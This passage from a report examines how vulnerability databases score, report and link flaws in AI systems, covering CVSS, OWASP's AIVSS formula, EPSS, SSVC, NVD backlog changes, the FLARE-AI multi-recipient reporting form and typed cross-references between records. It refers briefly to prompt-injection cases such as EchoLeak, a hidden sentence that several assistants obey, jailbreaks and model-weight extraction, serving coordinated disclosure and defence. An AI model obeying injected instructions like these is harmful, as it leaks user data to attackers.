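The biased hiring model is even harder to score because nobody is attacking it, so a scorer can't say how close the attacker is or what access they need. The rankings are untrustworthy, but the integrity metric measures an attacker's ability to change data, and nobody has changed any. Rating confidentiality, integrity and availability all as "none" would again give 0.0. Stretching integrity to "high" could give 7.5, the NVD's score for EchoLeak, whether the employer had ranked ten applicants or a million.

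A database should leave the CVSS field empty in both cases and record the test results instead. It should also record what the reply to the jailbreak would let someone do and how many decisions relied on the hiring model's rankings.

### OWASP's second score

OWASP is developing an additional score for AI agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), and released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

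The same bug can do more damage in a more capable system. OWASP gives the example of a bug that lets an attacker run commands on a database. Such a bug is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but much worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

The scorer starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and then rates the agent on ten factors. These include how freely it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, how long it remembers things and whether it can modify itself. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The rest is arithmetic:

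uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if there is a working demonstration, and 0.5 if nobody knows of an exploit. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because an attack on an agent is often just text, which anyone can copy. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak protections, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

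OWASP mentions a flaw that goes from a CVSS score of 2.1 to an AIVSS score of 7.1. Factors totaling 6.5 would account for this by adding about 4.98 (7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97) to the CVSS score. In such a case OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by removing tools or requiring more human approval, because patching the minor bug would leave most of the risk in place. This is good advice and the best argument for a second score.

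But the factors describe the agent, not the flaw. If two flaws in the same agent have the same threat multiplier and mitigations, AIVSS ranks them in the same order as CVSS and only moves their scores closer together near the top of the scale. With the factors above, a flaw with a CVSS score of zero would get 6.3. A biased hiring agent would get that score whether the bias was slight or severe.

The formula also counts some things twice. OWASP tells scorers to include every system the agent can reach when they choose the CVSS impact values, and then adds points for the agent's tools. OWASP also calls the CVSS score a floor, but strong mitigations can take the result well below it. With the same factors, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 would drop to 6.5.

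OWASP also describes the minimum mitigation factor of 0.67 as provisional, because it is based on agreement among the designers and has not yet been tested against real deployments. It warns against averaging the scores because they are ordinal, meaning that they show order but not distance. The same objection applies to the formula, which adds up ten ordinal ratings and multiplies the result. If evaluators struggle to agree on a CVSS score, asking them for ten more judgements is unlikely to make their scores more consistent.

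CVSS already has optional environmental metrics, which let an organisation adjust a score for its own systems. A company that runs agents could use those and treat OWASP's ten factors as a checklist for deciding what to restrict. A public database shouldn't present an AIVSS score as a property of a flaw, because the score would differ with each deployment. OWASP is also working on an SSVC-style decision tree for agents, which seems more promising because it wouldn't require arithmetic with the ratings.

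### The chance of exploitation

FIRST also publishes EPSS scores and updates them daily. The model behind them is trained on details of past CVEs, such as the supplier, the type of weakness, the age of the record, the words in its description and whether exploit code is public. It is also trained on data about whether anyone detected attempts to exploit each CVE. These detections come from security companies and research groups that run intrusion sensors and honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attackers. The model combines many small decision trees to estimate the probability that someone will detect exploitation of a CVE in the next 30 days.

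EchoLeak's EPSS score was 7.17% on 16 November 2026, higher than the scores of about 94% of CVEs, according to GCVE. FIRST may have changed it since, so anyone who quotes the score should give the date.

Another data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2025-53787, had a score of only 0.69% in August, according to STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025). That is close to the middle of all CVEs. Publicity may explain some of the gap with EchoLeak, which was famous and had published demonstrations.

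EPSS can't cover a flaw that has no CVE ID, because the model is trained on CVE Records and the sensors match what they detect to CVE IDs. A jailbreak with no CVE ID would have no EPSS score even if thousands of people used it every day, making the chance of exploitation effectively 100%.

Attacks on hosted AI services are hard to detect from outside. An attack like EchoLeak arrives as an ordinary email and takes effect inside Microsoft's systems. A decoy machine has no Copilot to attack, and a sensor on another company's network has little to detect. Microsoft may find the attack in its logs, but FIRST can't use that evidence unless Microsoft shares it. A low score for a hosted assistant may therefore mean only that nobody outside the company could have noticed an attack.

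EchoLeak's high score is just as hard to interpret. The 7% is at most the chance that a sensor will pick up something that looks like an attempt. It can't be the chance that someone will steal data this way, because Microsoft has already fixed the service and customers have no old copies to attack. EPSS is much more useful for an AI library that people install on their own servers, because attackers and sensors can find the library like any other software.

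### From a score to an action

CERT/CC's parent institute developed SSVC, and CISA has its own version. CISA publishes three values for a CVE: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether a successful attacker would gain partial or total control. Each organisation then adds its own judgement of how much its work and the public's wellbeing depend on the product. The decision tree leads to one of four results, ranging from "track", which means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, to "act", which means fixing it as soon as possible.

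For EchoLeak, CISA's values are no exploitation, an automatable attack and total impact. These lead most organisations to "track", and those that depend heavily on the product to "attend", which means fixing the flaw sooner than usual. But Microsoft had already fixed the service, so the sensible action for a customer was to ask whether its own data had leaked, which isn't one of the four results.

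SSVC values need dates as much as EPSS scores do. The change log in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA rated the impact as partial on the day of publication and had changed it to total by 14 June 2025. CISA's exploitation value is still the "none" dated 14 June, although vuln.today's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) logged public exploit code in February 2026. If that code works, the value should now be "public PoC", SSVC's middle option, which is for flaws with a public demonstration.

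The NVD began showing CISA's SSVC values on 17 June 2026, along with the lists of affected products that CNAs supply. Tech Jacks Solutions' *NIST National Vulnerability Database (NVD) Expands to Include SSVC and "Affected" Information* (2026) estimates that this changed about 95% of existing records. The briefing is partly AI-generated, but EchoLeak's NVD entry supports its main point, since the entry was last modified that day and now contains both kinds of data. The entry gives only CISA's three SSVC values and no recommended action, so a database that copies them shouldn't tell readers that CISA wants them to "act".

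The US government is also relying less on severity scores. Kovacs (2026), in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*, reports that a new directive requires federal agencies to prioritise vulnerabilities by real-world risk, and that CISA planned to end its weekly bulletin on 28 September. According to a June alert from CISA (2026), the directive also covers when agencies must check whether attackers got in before the patch. This check matters for hosted AI services too.

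In its trial for AI companies, the CVE Program encourages them to have their models attempt an SSVC analysis of the bugs they find, and notes that CNAs don't commonly supply one. A model could reasonably assess whether an attacker could automate an attack, but not how much a particular hospital depends on the product, so the hospital should still make the final decision.

### What the NVD's limits mean for AI libraries

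Since April 2026, the NVD has added details only to CVEs that attackers have already exploited or that affect federal systems or critical software. The government's definition of critical software includes operating systems, web browsers and identity systems. A library for training or loading AI models doesn't clearly fit that definition, though CVEs in a widely used one may still qualify for added details because a federal agency runs it.

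Many smaller AI libraries will therefore get attention only after someone attacks them. A recent example is MONAI Label, a tool that uses AI to help people annotate medical images. CISA added a MONAI Label vulnerability to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*, so the NVD should now give it priority. The catalogue only includes vulnerabilities that have a CVE ID, evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on what users should do, so a jailbreak without a CVE ID is excluded.

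Old records are a problem too. NIST moved its backlog of CVEs published before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. It also used to re-examine every record that changed after its analysts had finished with it, but now does so only if it knows that the change matters. If a supplier later finds that a flaw in an AI library affects more versions, NIST's own list of affected products may stay wrong until somebody emails to ask for a correction.

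The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General reported that by August 2025, nearly 80% of CVE Program participants supplied severity scores and CISA filled in the rest. Wrong or missing product names probably do more damage than missing scores, because a scanner may then fail to find the library at all. The June change partly helps, since a maintainer's own list of affected versions now appears in the NVD without waiting for an analyst. But Tech Jacks Solutions warns that a scanner built for the NVD's older naming format may silently miss matches. People who run AI systems should check that their tools can read the new data.

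NIST may change the NVD again. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that NIST was asking the public how to modernise it for AI-assisted vulnerability research. For now, the maintainers of an AI library should assume that whatever they write in the CVE Record is all that users will get.

### How much harm an incident did

Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 for EchoLeak reflects what an attacker could do with the flaw. CISA found no exploitation when it assessed EchoLeak, so no harm was known at that point. In the Ray case, by contrast, attackers did an estimated $1 billion of damage, although people disagreed about whether what the attackers exploited was a vulnerability.

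A CVSS score rates the severity of a vulnerability, not the harm done in each incident. If an attacker uses the same flaw to steal a company's lunch menu and a clinic's patient records, the score is the same for both thefts. An incident database that copied the score into a harm field would rate them as equally harmful. It would also have no score to copy for a patient who took two medicines that a chatbot wrongly said were safe together.

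An incident record should instead describe who suffered, what happened to them, how many people were affected and whether anyone can remedy the harm. It should also distinguish confirmed harm from allegations. To combine these into one number, somebody would have to decide how many unfair job rejections equal one poisoning, and readers who disagreed could not undo the calculation. Separate fields let a health regulator search for injuries and an employment lawyer search for discrimination.

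Harm assessments also change as investigators learn more. The OECD's first entry on the Hugging Face break-in said that no customer data was stolen, but later evidence contradicted it. The editor should date each assessment and keep the old ones, so that someone who relied on an early version can see what changed.

### Who should score what

The supplier's CNA should normally provide the CVSS score, because it knows the product best. It may be tempted to score flaws in its own products too low, so an independent score is useful when people dispute the result. Microsoft scored EchoLeak higher than the NVD did, but one case doesn't show that suppliers usually avoid underrating their own flaws.

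| Question | Who should answer it | What an AI database should store |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the vulnerability? | The supplier's CNA, with a second opinion from CISA or the NVD if people dispute it | Every published CVSS score, with its vector |
| How likely is exploitation? | FIRST, or the supplier for a hosted service | The EPSS score and its date, or the supplier's statement |
| What should we do? | The organisation that uses the product | CISA's three SSVC values and their date |
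| How serious is the model's behaviour? | The tester and the developer | The success rate, number of attempts, model version and likely consequences |
| How much harm did the incident do? | The incident database's editors, using evidence from the people affected | Who suffered, how, how many and how certain this is |

Scoring a vulnerability shouldn't take longer than fixing it. At the CVE Program's July forum, Chris Nims of Capital One said engineers can spend more time deciding whether a vulnerability is exploitable than they would need to fix it. If an AI developer can remove a risky tool from an assistant within hours, it should do so without waiting for an agreed score.

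When an AI database quotes a score, it should give the number, the CVSS version, the vector, the scorer and the date. For EchoLeak, it could write "CVSS 3.1 base score 9.3 (Microsoft, June 2025) and 7.5 (NVD, entry last modified 17 June 2026)", with each vector alongside. It shouldn't average the two scores, because nobody gave the resulting 8.4.

This information is easily lost in other databases. vuln.today credits Microsoft's 9.3 to the NVD and lists the NVD as the only source. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the NVD's actual score of 7.5, while INCIBE gives 9.3 without naming the scorer. The NVD itself began displaying scores from outside contributors under their own names in 2024, according to notices on NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* page. In EchoLeak's entry, however, Microsoft's score comes first but is labeled "secondary", and the NVD's comes second but is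 labeled "primary". A program that takes the first score will get 9.3, and one that looks for the primary score will get 7.5.

EPSS scores change daily, so a database should either refresh them automatically or link to FIRST and store no number. If nobody has scored a flaw, the field should read "not scored" and give the reason. A zero would look like a finding that the flaw was harmless, and it would put the biased hiring model at the bottom when the database is sorted by severity.

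## Sending one report to several recipients

A supplier can't fix or score a flaw that nobody has reported to it. The researcher whose hidden sentence works on three AI assistants has to notify at least four organisations, each with its own form. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

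She would save most of that day if one form could send her report to every recipient. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for better infrastructure for reporting and coordination. The most developed attempt to build it is FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source website that opened as a demo on 1 July 2026.

### Twelve forms and 49 experts

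FLARE-AI grew out of a comparison of 12 reporting systems by Longpre and colleagues. The shortest form, OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, has seven fields, four of them compulsory. The longest, MITRE's, has 53, of which 15 are compulsory. CISA's form has the most compulsory fields, at 18 to 20.

A form with more fields doesn't always collect more kinds of information. The AI Incident Database's form has 19 fields and covers nine of the kinds of information the study looked for, while OpenAI's form has seven fields and covers 11.

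Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Eight belong to organisations that have a process for sharing reports or coordinating with others. The remaining four are OpenAI's form for harmful content and three public databases (AVID, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC). Anyone can read what those databases publish, but someone who reports a problem only to one of them can't assume the supplier will hear about it.

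Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the problem is already public. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know this to decide what to handle first, which makes sense because attackers can read public posts too. The other organisations could add the question to their forms.

The entries are not fully comparable. The OECD's entry is a reporting framework that some governments use internally, and the public can't submit anything through it. CISA's entry is its form for security incidents, so it shows little about how CISA takes reports of vulnerabilities.

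The team also consulted 49 people from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The main tension in the design is that reporters wanted a short form while recipients wanted detail. Only four of the 49 worked for CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE, although those organisations would have to handle many of the reports. Twelve of the 14 academics came from the authors' own universities. The team acknowledges that it focused on North American and European organisations, and none of the seven AI companies consulted is based in Asia. A Chinese developer might want different information, or might not accept reports through a third party.

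### One report, from first question to recipients

FLARE-AI's form opens with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the report stops there and the reporter is referred to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime. Some experts suggested also letting the reporter send a stripped-down report that names the model but contains none of the material. This would be useful, since the developer might otherwise not learn that its model has the problem.

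The other two answers sort the report into one of four types. Their names suggest this arrangement:

| | Someone could misuse the flaw | Nobody could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| **It has caused harm** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **It hasn't caused harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The researcher knows of no victim, but an attacker could clearly use her hidden sentence, so hers is a vulnerability report. A biased hiring model that has already kept applicants from getting jobs would be a real-world incident. If the employer hadn't started using the model, it would be a hazard.

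Reporters don't have to know any of these terms, which is an improvement on choosing among a dozen forms. But almost any flaw could help someone with bad intent, so the vulnerability category will include jailbreaks that get a model to explain how to pick a lock, and a CNA is unlikely to accept those.

The researcher must then fill in six fields: an identifier for herself, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The identifier presumably needn't be her name, since contact details are optional. She can also answer further questions, for a total of up to about 30 fields. The most useful for her case cover the steps to reproduce the attack, how often it works, and the session identifier, which would let each company find her test in its logs. If she skips these, the companies will probably write back to ask how many attempts she made.

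FLARE-AI turns her answers into a JSON-LD file. JSON is a common text format that stores information in labelled fields. The "LD" stands for linked data, which adds a shared definition for each label and links to things such as the developer's page about the affected model. Another organisation's software can then identify the product. Longpre and colleagues also describe converters that rewrite the report in the formats that CERT/CC, AVID and others use.

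At the last step, the site suggests recipients based on her answers, and she decides which of them get the report. The paper's routing rules would give roughly this result:

| Recipient | Would the site suggest it? | Should she send the report now? |
|---|---|---|
| The three AI companies | Yes, because she named their assistants | Yes, because they can fix the flaw |
| CERT/CC | Yes, because this is a security flaw | Yes, because several suppliers need to agree on a date |
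| AVID | Probably, because the flaw is specific to AI | Only without the text of the attack, until the companies have protected users |
| AI Incident Database | Probably not, because she reported no harm | Not unless she learns of a victim |

The reporter shouldn't automatically accept every suggested recipient, because each extra copy of a working attack makes a leak more likely. The design reduces this risk by giving full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases. The reporter can also request an embargo in the report, but recipients don't have to honor it. CERT/CC would still have to get three companies to agree on a date.

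FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report by default, so someone who broke into the site wouldn't find a store of unpatched flaws. Katie Moussouris saw the danger of such a store in Gold Eagle. But without a stored copy, nobody can correct a report in one place. If the researcher later finds that her attack works on only two of the assistants, she may have to tell every recipient herself.

### Errors in a well-formatted report

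A report in a standard format is easier to process but can still contain errors. Longpre and colleagues print a sample report in which someone recovered the final-layer weights of OpenAI's models by querying them. The field for the affected system names only GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description says that the complete sets of weights came from two other models, ada and babbage. A person reading the report would notice this, but software that searches by the system field would miss ada and babbage. OpenAI would have received the report anyway because it made all three models. If the models had come from different companies, the same error could have left one company uninformed.

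The sample is also marked "yes" on the question about harm, although its author found the flaw by testing and describes no victim except OpenAI, which lost some secrecy. If an incident database imported such reports automatically, it would count experiments as incidents. An editor should check the answer about harm before publishing a report.

A FLARE-AI report on a security flaw includes the fields that a CVE Record would need, such as the type of weakness and the access an attacker requires. Longpre and colleagues say that this enables submission to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) through MITRE. The fields would save a CNA some data entry, but they don't make the flaw eligible for a CVE ID. A CNA still has to apply its usual tests, and the first to do so is normally the supplier's own CNA, not MITRE.

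Model extraction, the attack in the sample, is one of the paper's examples of a flaw with CVE-compatible fields. But it rarely qualifies for a CVE ID, even if every field in the report is filled in.

The paper also says that a reporter's severity rating can fill in CVSS metrics. But the sample's rating is one word, "high", and a CVSS score depends on several separate choices. A recipient should therefore store the rating only as the reporter's opinion.

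The account of CVE is the weakest part of the paper. It says that only two CVEs related to machine learning have been recorded, whereas Maugeri counted roughly 2,000 concerning AI. The paper's survey of reporting forms is much more reliable.

### Who saves the time?

FLARE-AI should clearly reduce duplicate filing, in which one reporter types the same facts into several forms. Making copies easier to send does not prevent duplicate handling, where several recipients each read, check and answer the same report. It could make duplicate handling worse, since a reporter who would once have written to one company can now write to eight with hardly any extra effort.

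Each of the three companies has to test its own assistant, because a result from one doesn't show whether the others are vulnerable. But CERT/CC and AVID could easily repeat each other's work. Her one-in-100 attack calls for about 300 attempts per assistant, so if both organizations tested all three assistants, they would make about 1,800 attempts, on top of whatever the companies had already done.

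Bad reports waste even more time. If 100 people each send a worthless report to five recipients instead of one, analysts have to reject 500 reports instead of 100, and they were already struggling with triage before FLARE-AI opened. The site is also meant for the general public. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, introduced it to WIRED's readers as a place to go if they feared a chatbot was leaking their personal information. Ordinary users may well find problems that specialists miss, but they will also send many reports about harmless oddities.

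Recipients would receive duplicates even if every reporter used the same form. Bean (2026), in *Insights into the CVD Process*, writes that the Idaho National Laboratory team that supports CISA learns of vulnerabilities from direct reports, from public sources that the team searches, and from CISA's own analysis. The same flaw can therefore arrive more than once. ExecutiveGov reports that CISA regards Gold Eagle as an additional channel for reports, so a bug in an AI framework could also arrive that way.

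The best way to limit duplicate work would be to name one lead recipient on every copy of the report and list the others. In the hidden-sentence case, CERT/CC should lead. The companies would send it their test results, and AVID would write its record from those results without repeating the tests. If CERT/CC declined the case, it would tell everyone on the list, and one of the companies could take over.

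FLARE-AI already has some of the features needed to send one report to several recipients. The sample report contains a unique identifier, so two recipients could quickly tell that they had the same submission. The identifier wouldn't help them match a second person's report of the same flaw, because that report would have a different one. The sample report also lists where the reporter plans to disclose the flaw, and coordination bodies asked for a field showing where the reporter has already sent the report.

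Nobody has yet shown that reporters save more time than recipients lose. Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had already found, and the team then fixed confusing terms and added missing "unknown" options. These sessions are good evidence that people can use the form, but they can't show whether more people will report flaws or whether suppliers will fix them sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. A fair trial would split similar flaws between FLARE-AI and separate forms, then compare how many affected suppliers learned of each flaw and how many hours everyone spent on it.

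### From a demo to a working service

The paper describes automatic delivery to a choice of dozens of organisations, by email or through direct connections between computer systems. But Zhu and colleagues explained at the launch that the service, which opened in July, delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a file and a list of where to send the report. A reporter who selected eight organisations could therefore believe she had notified them all when most had received nothing.

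The project doesn't appear to have published figures since then on how many reports it has delivered or how many led to a fix. There is also no public sign that the larger AI companies have started taking its reports automatically, though Anthropic and Google helped with the design.

The connection to CERT/CC is the best documented. Carnegie Mellon University credits Greg Strom, a software engineer at CERT/CC's parent institute, with linking FLARE-AI to CERT/CC's platform, VINCE. At the time, one link to VINCE could serve both CERT/CC and CISA, because CISA also told people to report vulnerabilities there.

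That changed when CISA moved to VINCE-NT in September. Neither Poireault nor French (2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*) mentions FLARE-AI in covering the move.

FLARE-AI's link to CERT/CC may well still work, because CISA's instructions concern reports meant for CISA, and CERT/CC has long taken its own reports through VINCE, from people with or without an account. But CERT Coordination Center's *VINCE* page named CISA as the platform's sponsor. If CISA stops paying for VINCE, CERT/CC will need another source of money to keep it running and to review FLARE-AI's reports.

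A report that FLARE-AI sends to VINCE may no longer reach CISA, so the project needs a separate connection to VINCE-NT. That connection may not be hard to build, because FLARE-AI's design includes output in the Common Security Advisory Framework, a standard format for security advisories, and VINCE-NT's status information follows that format more closely than VINCE's did.

VINCE-NT's scope may be a bigger obstacle. French quotes CISA as saying the platform is for "vulnerabilities which may receive a CVE ID". The hidden sentence should qualify, but a biased hiring model and most jailbreaks wouldn't, even though CISA's legal definition of a vulnerability is broader. FLARE-AI should therefore send CISA only the accepted reports that might qualify, and tell the people who submitted the others that CISA is unlikely to act on them.

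For now, the researcher can write her report in FLARE-AI, then download the file and send it to the three companies and CERT/CC herself. If she uses automatic delivery instead, she should not assume that anyone at CERT/CC has seen the report until they send her a report number.

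## Linking records between databases

The researcher's hidden sentence could lead to a CVE Record for each of the three assistants, a public note from CERT/CC and an entry in AVID. If someone later uses it to steal a person's email, the AI Incident Database may add an incident. Each record will have its own number, so anyone who finds one needs a way to find the others.

Most databases offer a list of web links, which works for a person with time to open each one. But a program can't tell from the address whether a page describes the same flaw, a similar flaw in another product, or an attack that used the flaw. A link may even be there to show that two vulnerabilities are different, as Jacobs (2026) points out in *Vulnerability relationships in CNA and ADP containers*, a draft proposal to change the CVE Record format.

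### Five ways to connect two records

A cross-reference is a link with a type, which explains how the two records are connected. Linking flaws to incidents takes at least five types:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same issue | Both records describe one flaw, or both describe one event | An AVID entry and a CVE Record for the same bug |
| Exploited in | An attacker used this vulnerability in this incident | A bug in a file-transfer program, and the theft of a clinic's files |
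| Caused by | This incident resulted from this flaw or hazard, with no attacker | An unfair job rejection, and the biased model behind it |
| Variant of | A separate flaw or event with the same cause | A second assistant that obeys the same hidden sentence |
| Supersedes | This record replaces that one | A corrected entry, and the duplicate it replaces |

"Same issue" is the strongest claim. It works in both directions and it chains, meaning that if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. The middle three don't chain this way, so two thefts that exploited the same bug are still separate incidents.

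Jacobs proposes six types of link between CVE Records: "same as", "related to", "distinct from", "superseded by", "possibly same as" and "possibly related to". He prefers the word "possibly" to a numerical confidence score. "Distinct from" is useful when people keep confusing two bugs. The proposal covers only links between vulnerability records, so AI incident programmes would have to add types such as "exploited in" and "caused by" themselves.

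Some records also contain others. CERT/CC published a single note about Android apps that failed to check security certificates, and it eventually covered 23,667 apps. *On the Complexities of Vulnerability Identity* explains that CERT/CC also gave each app its own number. None of those numbers identifies the "same issue" as the note. GCVE (2026), which lets organisations publish vulnerability records without a central authority, uses the relationship types "superset", "subset" and "overlap" for such cases. AVID would need something similar if it resumed writing records of general failure patterns, since one pattern could cover hundreds of CVEs.

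GCVE also has a relationship type called "opposes", which a publisher can use when it doesn't accept that another publisher's record describes a vulnerability. This would suit disputes like the one over Ray, because readers could find both positions.

### Three incidents, one vulnerability

Suppose a framework for AI agents has a vulnerability that lets strangers read any file an agent can open. Attackers exploit it against a clinic in March, a law firm in April and a school in May. An incident database records each attack, but its software offers only one type of link, "same issue", so the editor uses that to connect all three incidents to the vulnerability's CVE ID.

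A program that follows these links will treat the records from the clinic, the law firm and the school as the same incident and may merge them, which would reduce the count from three to one. Someone looking for medical cases may then find an entry with a title about a school. If the law firm later discovers that its files leaked in some other way, and the editor withdraws its record, the clinic's record may disappear too.

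The number of false matches grows faster than the number of incidents. Three wrong links produce three false matches between incidents, but 20 produce 190 (20 × 19 ÷ 2). An "exploited in" link keeps the incidents separate and still lets a program list everyone attacked through the vulnerability.

Vulnerability databases already have a milder form of this problem. OSV, a format and database for flaws in open-source software, distinguishes "aliases", which are other names for the same vulnerability, from "related" records. The Go programming language team compared its records with OSV's and noted in *data/reports* that OSV sometimes treats two IDs as aliases when the team would call them only related. It then separated the two groups as best it could.

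Such mistakes matter because software acts on the links. OSV has a third field, "upstream", which connects a Linux distributor's notice to the original CVEs it fixes. According to *Supporting the upstream field in OSV* (Lowe and Gong, 2025), OSV's scanner displays the distributor's notice and hides the CVEs grouped under it. This saves people from reviewing the same bug several times. But if one of those links were wrong, the scanner could hide a bug that the notice didn't fix.

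There is probably no minimum set of facts that proves two records describe the same vulnerability. Art Manion, a member of the CVE Board, came to this conclusion after trying with colleagues to define one. He explains in Help Net Security's *Fixing vulnerability data quality requires fixing the architecture first* that the facts needed vary from case to case and change over time. An editor who isn't sure whether two records match should therefore choose "possibly the same", which someone can strengthen later.

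### Where each format keeps its links

| Format | Where a link can go | Does the link have a type? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE Record | A list of up to 512 references | Partly, through tags |
| OSV | Aliases, related and upstream | Yes |
| GitHub advisory | Its own ID and a CVE ID, plus references | Yes, for the CVE ID |
| STIX 2.1 | External references and relationship objects | Yes, for relationship objects |
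| AVID report | References and the description | No |
| AI Incident Database | News reports, similar incidents and editors' notes | Only for similar incidents |
| OECD reporting framework | Supporting material | No |

The tags in a CVE Record mostly describe the kind of page a link leads to, such as a patch or a supplier's advisory. The format, as copied in Ubuntu's vulnerability tracker, has a "related" tag for pages about a different but connected vulnerability, but no tag for incidents.

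The CVE Program's format also has a field for "taxonomy mappings", which connect a CVE to an item in a named classification and let the CNA describe the connection in its own words. An AI database could try to put incident numbers in this field, but that would be risky because the field might be removed. Participants at an October 2025 workshop discussed removing it because the format had become too complicated, according to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025).

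STIX 2.1, the format behind MITRE's AI incident sharing, is the most flexible. Any object can have external references, each with the name of a source and an ID in that source, such as a CVE ID. STIX also treats a relationship as an object, with a type such as "duplicate-of". But the incident object in version 2.1 is little more than a name and a description, and the standard defines no specific relationship between an incident and a vulnerability, so MITRE and its members would have to agree on one.

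The AI Incident Database has no dedicated field for CVE IDs, so an editor would have to put an ID in the text. The OECD's framework has 29 criteria, mainly about the event, the harm and the AI system. A government that builds a form from it could easily add a field for CVE IDs.

### What real entries contain

Among a handful of real entries, OSV's *PYSEC 2026 461* (2026) has the best links to other databases. It describes a flaw in PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents, and lists CVE-2026-40088 and a GitHub advisory as aliases, so a program can find both without reading the description.

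AVID's entries are harder for a program to use. Report R1665 (AVID, 2026) covers CVE-2025-23360, a flaw in NVIDIA's NeMo framework. The CVE ID is in the text, and the table of affected products lists only the type "System" and the name "NeMo Framework", with no version. Entry R1668 (AVID, 2026), which covers the data-labelling tool Label Studio, has plain links to the NVD, a GitHub advisory and a code change.

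A person can follow all of these, and many of the 2026 reports listed in AVID's *Database* have a CVE ID in the title. But a program would have to extract the ID from the text and guess whether it was the subject of the report or only a comparison. This should be easy to fix, because AVID's software can already import NVD entries by CVE ID and could save the ID in a separate field at the same time.

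Links from vulnerability records to AI databases are harder to find. GitLab's record for its prompt injection flaw links only to GitLab's issue tracker and a HackerOne report, and CIRCL reproduces the same two links. JFrog's CVE Record and the AI Incident Database's entry for the Hugging Face break-in don't link to each other.

These entries are too few to show how common links are overall, but CVE records probably seldom link back to incident reports. A CNA usually writes its record when the supplier releases a fix, which may be long before anyone reports an incident, and it has little reason to add a link later. Jacobs also notes that links added to one database are not automatically copied to another.

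Each CVE Record has a section for the CNA that assigned the ID, and can have others for authorised data publishers, which are organisations the CVE Program allows to add information. CISA already adds its SSVC values this way and could also add links to confirmed AI incidents, so AI programmes don't have to wait for CNAs to add them.

An even simpler solution is a public table that matches incident numbers to CVE IDs and gives the type of each link. A precedent is MITRE's *CVE Reference Key/Maps*, a set of files that match other organisations' advisories to CVE entries. The AI Incident Database could publish such a table without anyone's permission, and a company could check it against the list of CVEs in its own software.

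### Two records, one name, different systems

Before an editor can decide that two records describe the same issue, they have to establish that both are about the same system. This is difficult even for ordinary software. Manion cites research that found inconsistencies in 50.18% of the vendor names in the NVD's product identifiers.

Two databases may also list different parts of the same AI system. A CVE Record may list the application, as NVIDIA prefers, while an AI flaw database lists the model. A search for matching product names would then miss the connection.

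Records about hosted models are also hard to link because the models can change over time. Suppose an AVID report from March and an incident record from June name the same assistant, but the company retrained its model in April and rewrote the assistant's instructions in May without changing the version number either time. The two records describe different systems, and the flaw from March may have had nothing to do with the harm in June.

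Both records should therefore include the date someone observed the behaviour as well as the publication date. They should also use the most specific model name available. Some developers offer programmers dated model names, along with a shorter name that they redirect to newer models. The dated name is much better for a record, but the developer can still change the filters, tools and instructions around the model, so only the developer's logs can confirm exactly which system a user encountered.

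Companies also rename products, as Google did when Bard became Gemini. GCVE is developing fixed identifiers for suppliers and products, with links that record synonyms and name changes. These would help a program connect records from before and after a name change.

### Package URLs and AI bills of materials

A package URL is a standard short name for a piece of downloadable software. PraisonAI's is "pkg:pypi/praisonai", in which "pypi" refers to the main public library of Python software. CVE Records have been able to include package URLs since October 2025, when the CVE Program released *CVE Record Format version 5.2.0*. Package URLs are optional. They can't contain a version because the record lists affected versions separately.

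Package URLs solve much of the naming problem for AI frameworks. They also help with open models, because the package URL standard has a type for models on Hugging Face, which identifies each revision by a unique code. A CVE Record for a poisoned model could give the package URL and include the revision's code in its list of versions. But anyone can upload the same file elsewhere under another name, so the record should also give the file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents.

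Package URLs are much less useful for hosted models, which users don't download. At the October workshop, Andrew Lilley Brinker of MITRE recommended a "generic" type for commercial products that aren't publicly available, but two databases could still list the same assistant under different generic names.

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and other components in an AI system. Colter and colleagues recommend giving one to users so they can detect vulnerable components. At the CVE Program's July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat suggested putting package URLs in software bills of materials and searching them directly. If the makers of AI assistants did this, CERT/CC could quickly find every assistant built on a vulnerable model.

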